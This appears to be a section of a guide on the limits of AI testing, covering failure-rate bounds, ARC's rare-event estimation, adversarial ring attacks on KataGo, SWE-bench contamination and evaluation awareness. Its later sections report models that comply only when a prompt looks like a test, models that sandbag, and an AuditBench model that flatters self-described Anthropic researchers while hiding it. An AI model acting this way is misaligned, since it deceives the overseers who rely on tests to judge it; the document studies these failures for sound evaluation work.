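The 1% limit holds only if the trials are independent and the oracle detects every failure. Suppose the 300 prompts come from ten templates with 30 versions each, and whether the policy fails depends only on the template. The tester then has only ten independent trials, and the limit rises to 26%. If the trials are independent but the oracle detects only 72% of failures, the limit rises to about 1.4%. Planting faults is one way to measure that percentage.

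The limit also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. Suppose 1% of the test questions for an assistant are about drug doses, and the assistant gets half of those wrong and everything else right. Its failure rate on the test distribution is 0.5%, so it has a 22% chance of passing 300 trials in a row. If a pharmacy adopts the assistant and 20% of its customers' questions are about doses, the failure rate rises to 10%.

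If no input is more than $k$ times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most $k$ times the rate in testing. Here $k = 20$, so a limit of 1% in testing becomes 20% in use. If some inputs occur in use but never in testing, no value of $k$ works and the tests give no limit. They also give no limit when someone searches for inputs that cause failures, or when training moves a policy towards responses that its reward model overrates. Passing 300 hand-picked tests doesn't support the 1% figure either, because they aren't a random sample.

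### Estimating failures that never appear in a sample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the probability of rare failures from a network's internal computation, without waiting for one to occur. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Estimating this probability by sampling outputs would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about three million.

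The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. The method therefore needs a correct account of how the parts of the network affect each other.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has such an account, roughly no longer than the network itself. An algorithm could use it to estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling does in the same computing time. The account would be for the algorithm to read, and people might not understand it.

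ARC's algorithm is not allowed to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose the explanation so far suggests an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on all 100 inputs the algorithm tries. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. ARC's algorithm would count only those 100 inputs and estimate it as $100/2^n$, where $2^n$ is the number of possible inputs, until the explanation included a reason for the output to be 1 elsewhere. This caution is deliberate, because a network might behave well only on the inputs that people check.

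In 2025, ARC found an algorithm for networks with random weights that did as well as sampling in experiments. ARC also made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. In a later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that the algorithm for random networks now takes less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy.

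Training gives useful networks structure that random networks lack, and the algorithm has to take it into account. ARC plans to record this structure as it forms, since it may be impossible to recover from the finished weights. According to the overview, ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of this step. It has also spent little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, or on defining which outputs count as bad. Testers therefore cannot yet use this work to estimate the failure rate of a trained language model.

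### Go programs that lose to unusual play

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, shows how much tests can miss when they leave out some kinds of situations. It plays far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an adversary that beat it by playing in a way that strong players don't. The adversary lured KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones and then captured it. Amateurs can easily learn to defend against this. Games against normal opponents, however many, would not have put a useful limit on how often KataGo loses to this adversary.

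In December 2022, KataGo's developer set a small share of its training games to start from positions with such rings. By May 2023 this seemed to have worked. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that, even without looking ahead, the retrained network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against the later versions of KataGo and found that the weakness was still there. The table shows how often the adversaries won. "Visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

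| KataGo version | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original ring attack | No search | 6% |
| May 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |

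The 27% comes from the researchers' own summary, *Beyond the Board*. The gift attack does not involve rings. In it, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rules then forbid the move it needs in reply. Training this adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

On a regression test built from the original attack, retraining would have cut KataGo's failure rate from 97% to 6%, and a developer might have considered the problem solved. Retraining made KataGo somewhat harder to attack, as later attacks tended to need more training or worked less well when KataGo searched more. But KataGo mostly learned to handle the positions it had practised.

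Tseng and colleagues then tried a more thorough defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained an adversary against KataGo and then retrained KataGo against that adversary. With enough search, the final version won nearly all its games against every adversary it had trained against. But a new adversary that had not trained against any of the intermediate versions used yet another kind of ring to win 81% of its games against the final version at 512 visits, after less than 5% as much training computation.

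They also replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the type that language models use, and ring attacks still worked. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that several other Go programs have the same weakness. The researchers suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that play as it does. The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so they don't show whether later versions of KataGo are safer.

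Searching for failures with a newly trained adversary is therefore a much better test than replaying old attacks, but it can also miss some. In three of the nine rounds, the adversary did poorly against the version it was trained to beat, which made that version look robust. The adversary from the last round later beat all three versions. A tester who reports finding no failures should run several searches from different starting points and report how much computation they used.

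### Training on the tests

A model can also pass because it has seen the tests, or their answers, during training. The fixes for the problems in SWE-bench Verified and much of the discussion about them are public. OpenAI became suspicious when one of its models solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of these, the model's reasoning mentioned a feature that the tests required, which it had learned from a later version of the software. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks.

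OpenAI no longer reports scores on this benchmark and recommends tests that their authors keep private. In the meantime, it suggests SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark. It found fewer and milder signs of the problem there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

Tests that a model hasn't seen can still be incomplete. SWE-bench Pro is newer than SWE-bench Verified, but its tests were no better at rejecting wrong patches. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

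A tester can measure the effect of training on the tests by writing new tests of the same kind. Suppose a model passes 90% of 200 old tests and 75% of 200 new ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 22 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the new tests might be harder. The tester can check by running both sets on a model whose training ended before the old tests became public. If that model does equally well on both, the difficulty is probably similar.

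Fresh tests, like reused seeds, become less reliable once a developer has used their results to choose between versions or decide what to train on next, even if the tests themselves stay private. A battery that has to last for many releases needs one set of tests that developers use freely and another that they run only before a release.

### Behaving differently when a test is recognisable

New and secret tests don't help if the model can tell that they are tests, as GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes seems to. Santos-Grueiro's fine-tuned model, which complied only when the prompt showed signs of evaluation, would pass any number of new tests written in the usual style.

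A related worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which testers who could only send prompts and read the replies could not identify the sandbagging models. In another experiment, where testers had additional tools, three of four teams found a hidden objective.

One remedy is to make the tests look like ordinary use, for example by building them from real conversations. Another is to use a metamorphic relation, in which the tester writes each request twice, once in the style of a test and once in the style of a real user, and checks that the model behaves the same way both times. A difference is strong evidence of a problem, but a match shows only that the model doesn't respond to the features the tester changed.

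One of the behaviours in AuditBench shows how hard it can be to guess the right feature. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and behaves normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. It found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs when it used a tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model then produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. Those runs used models with the weaker of the two kinds of concealment training.
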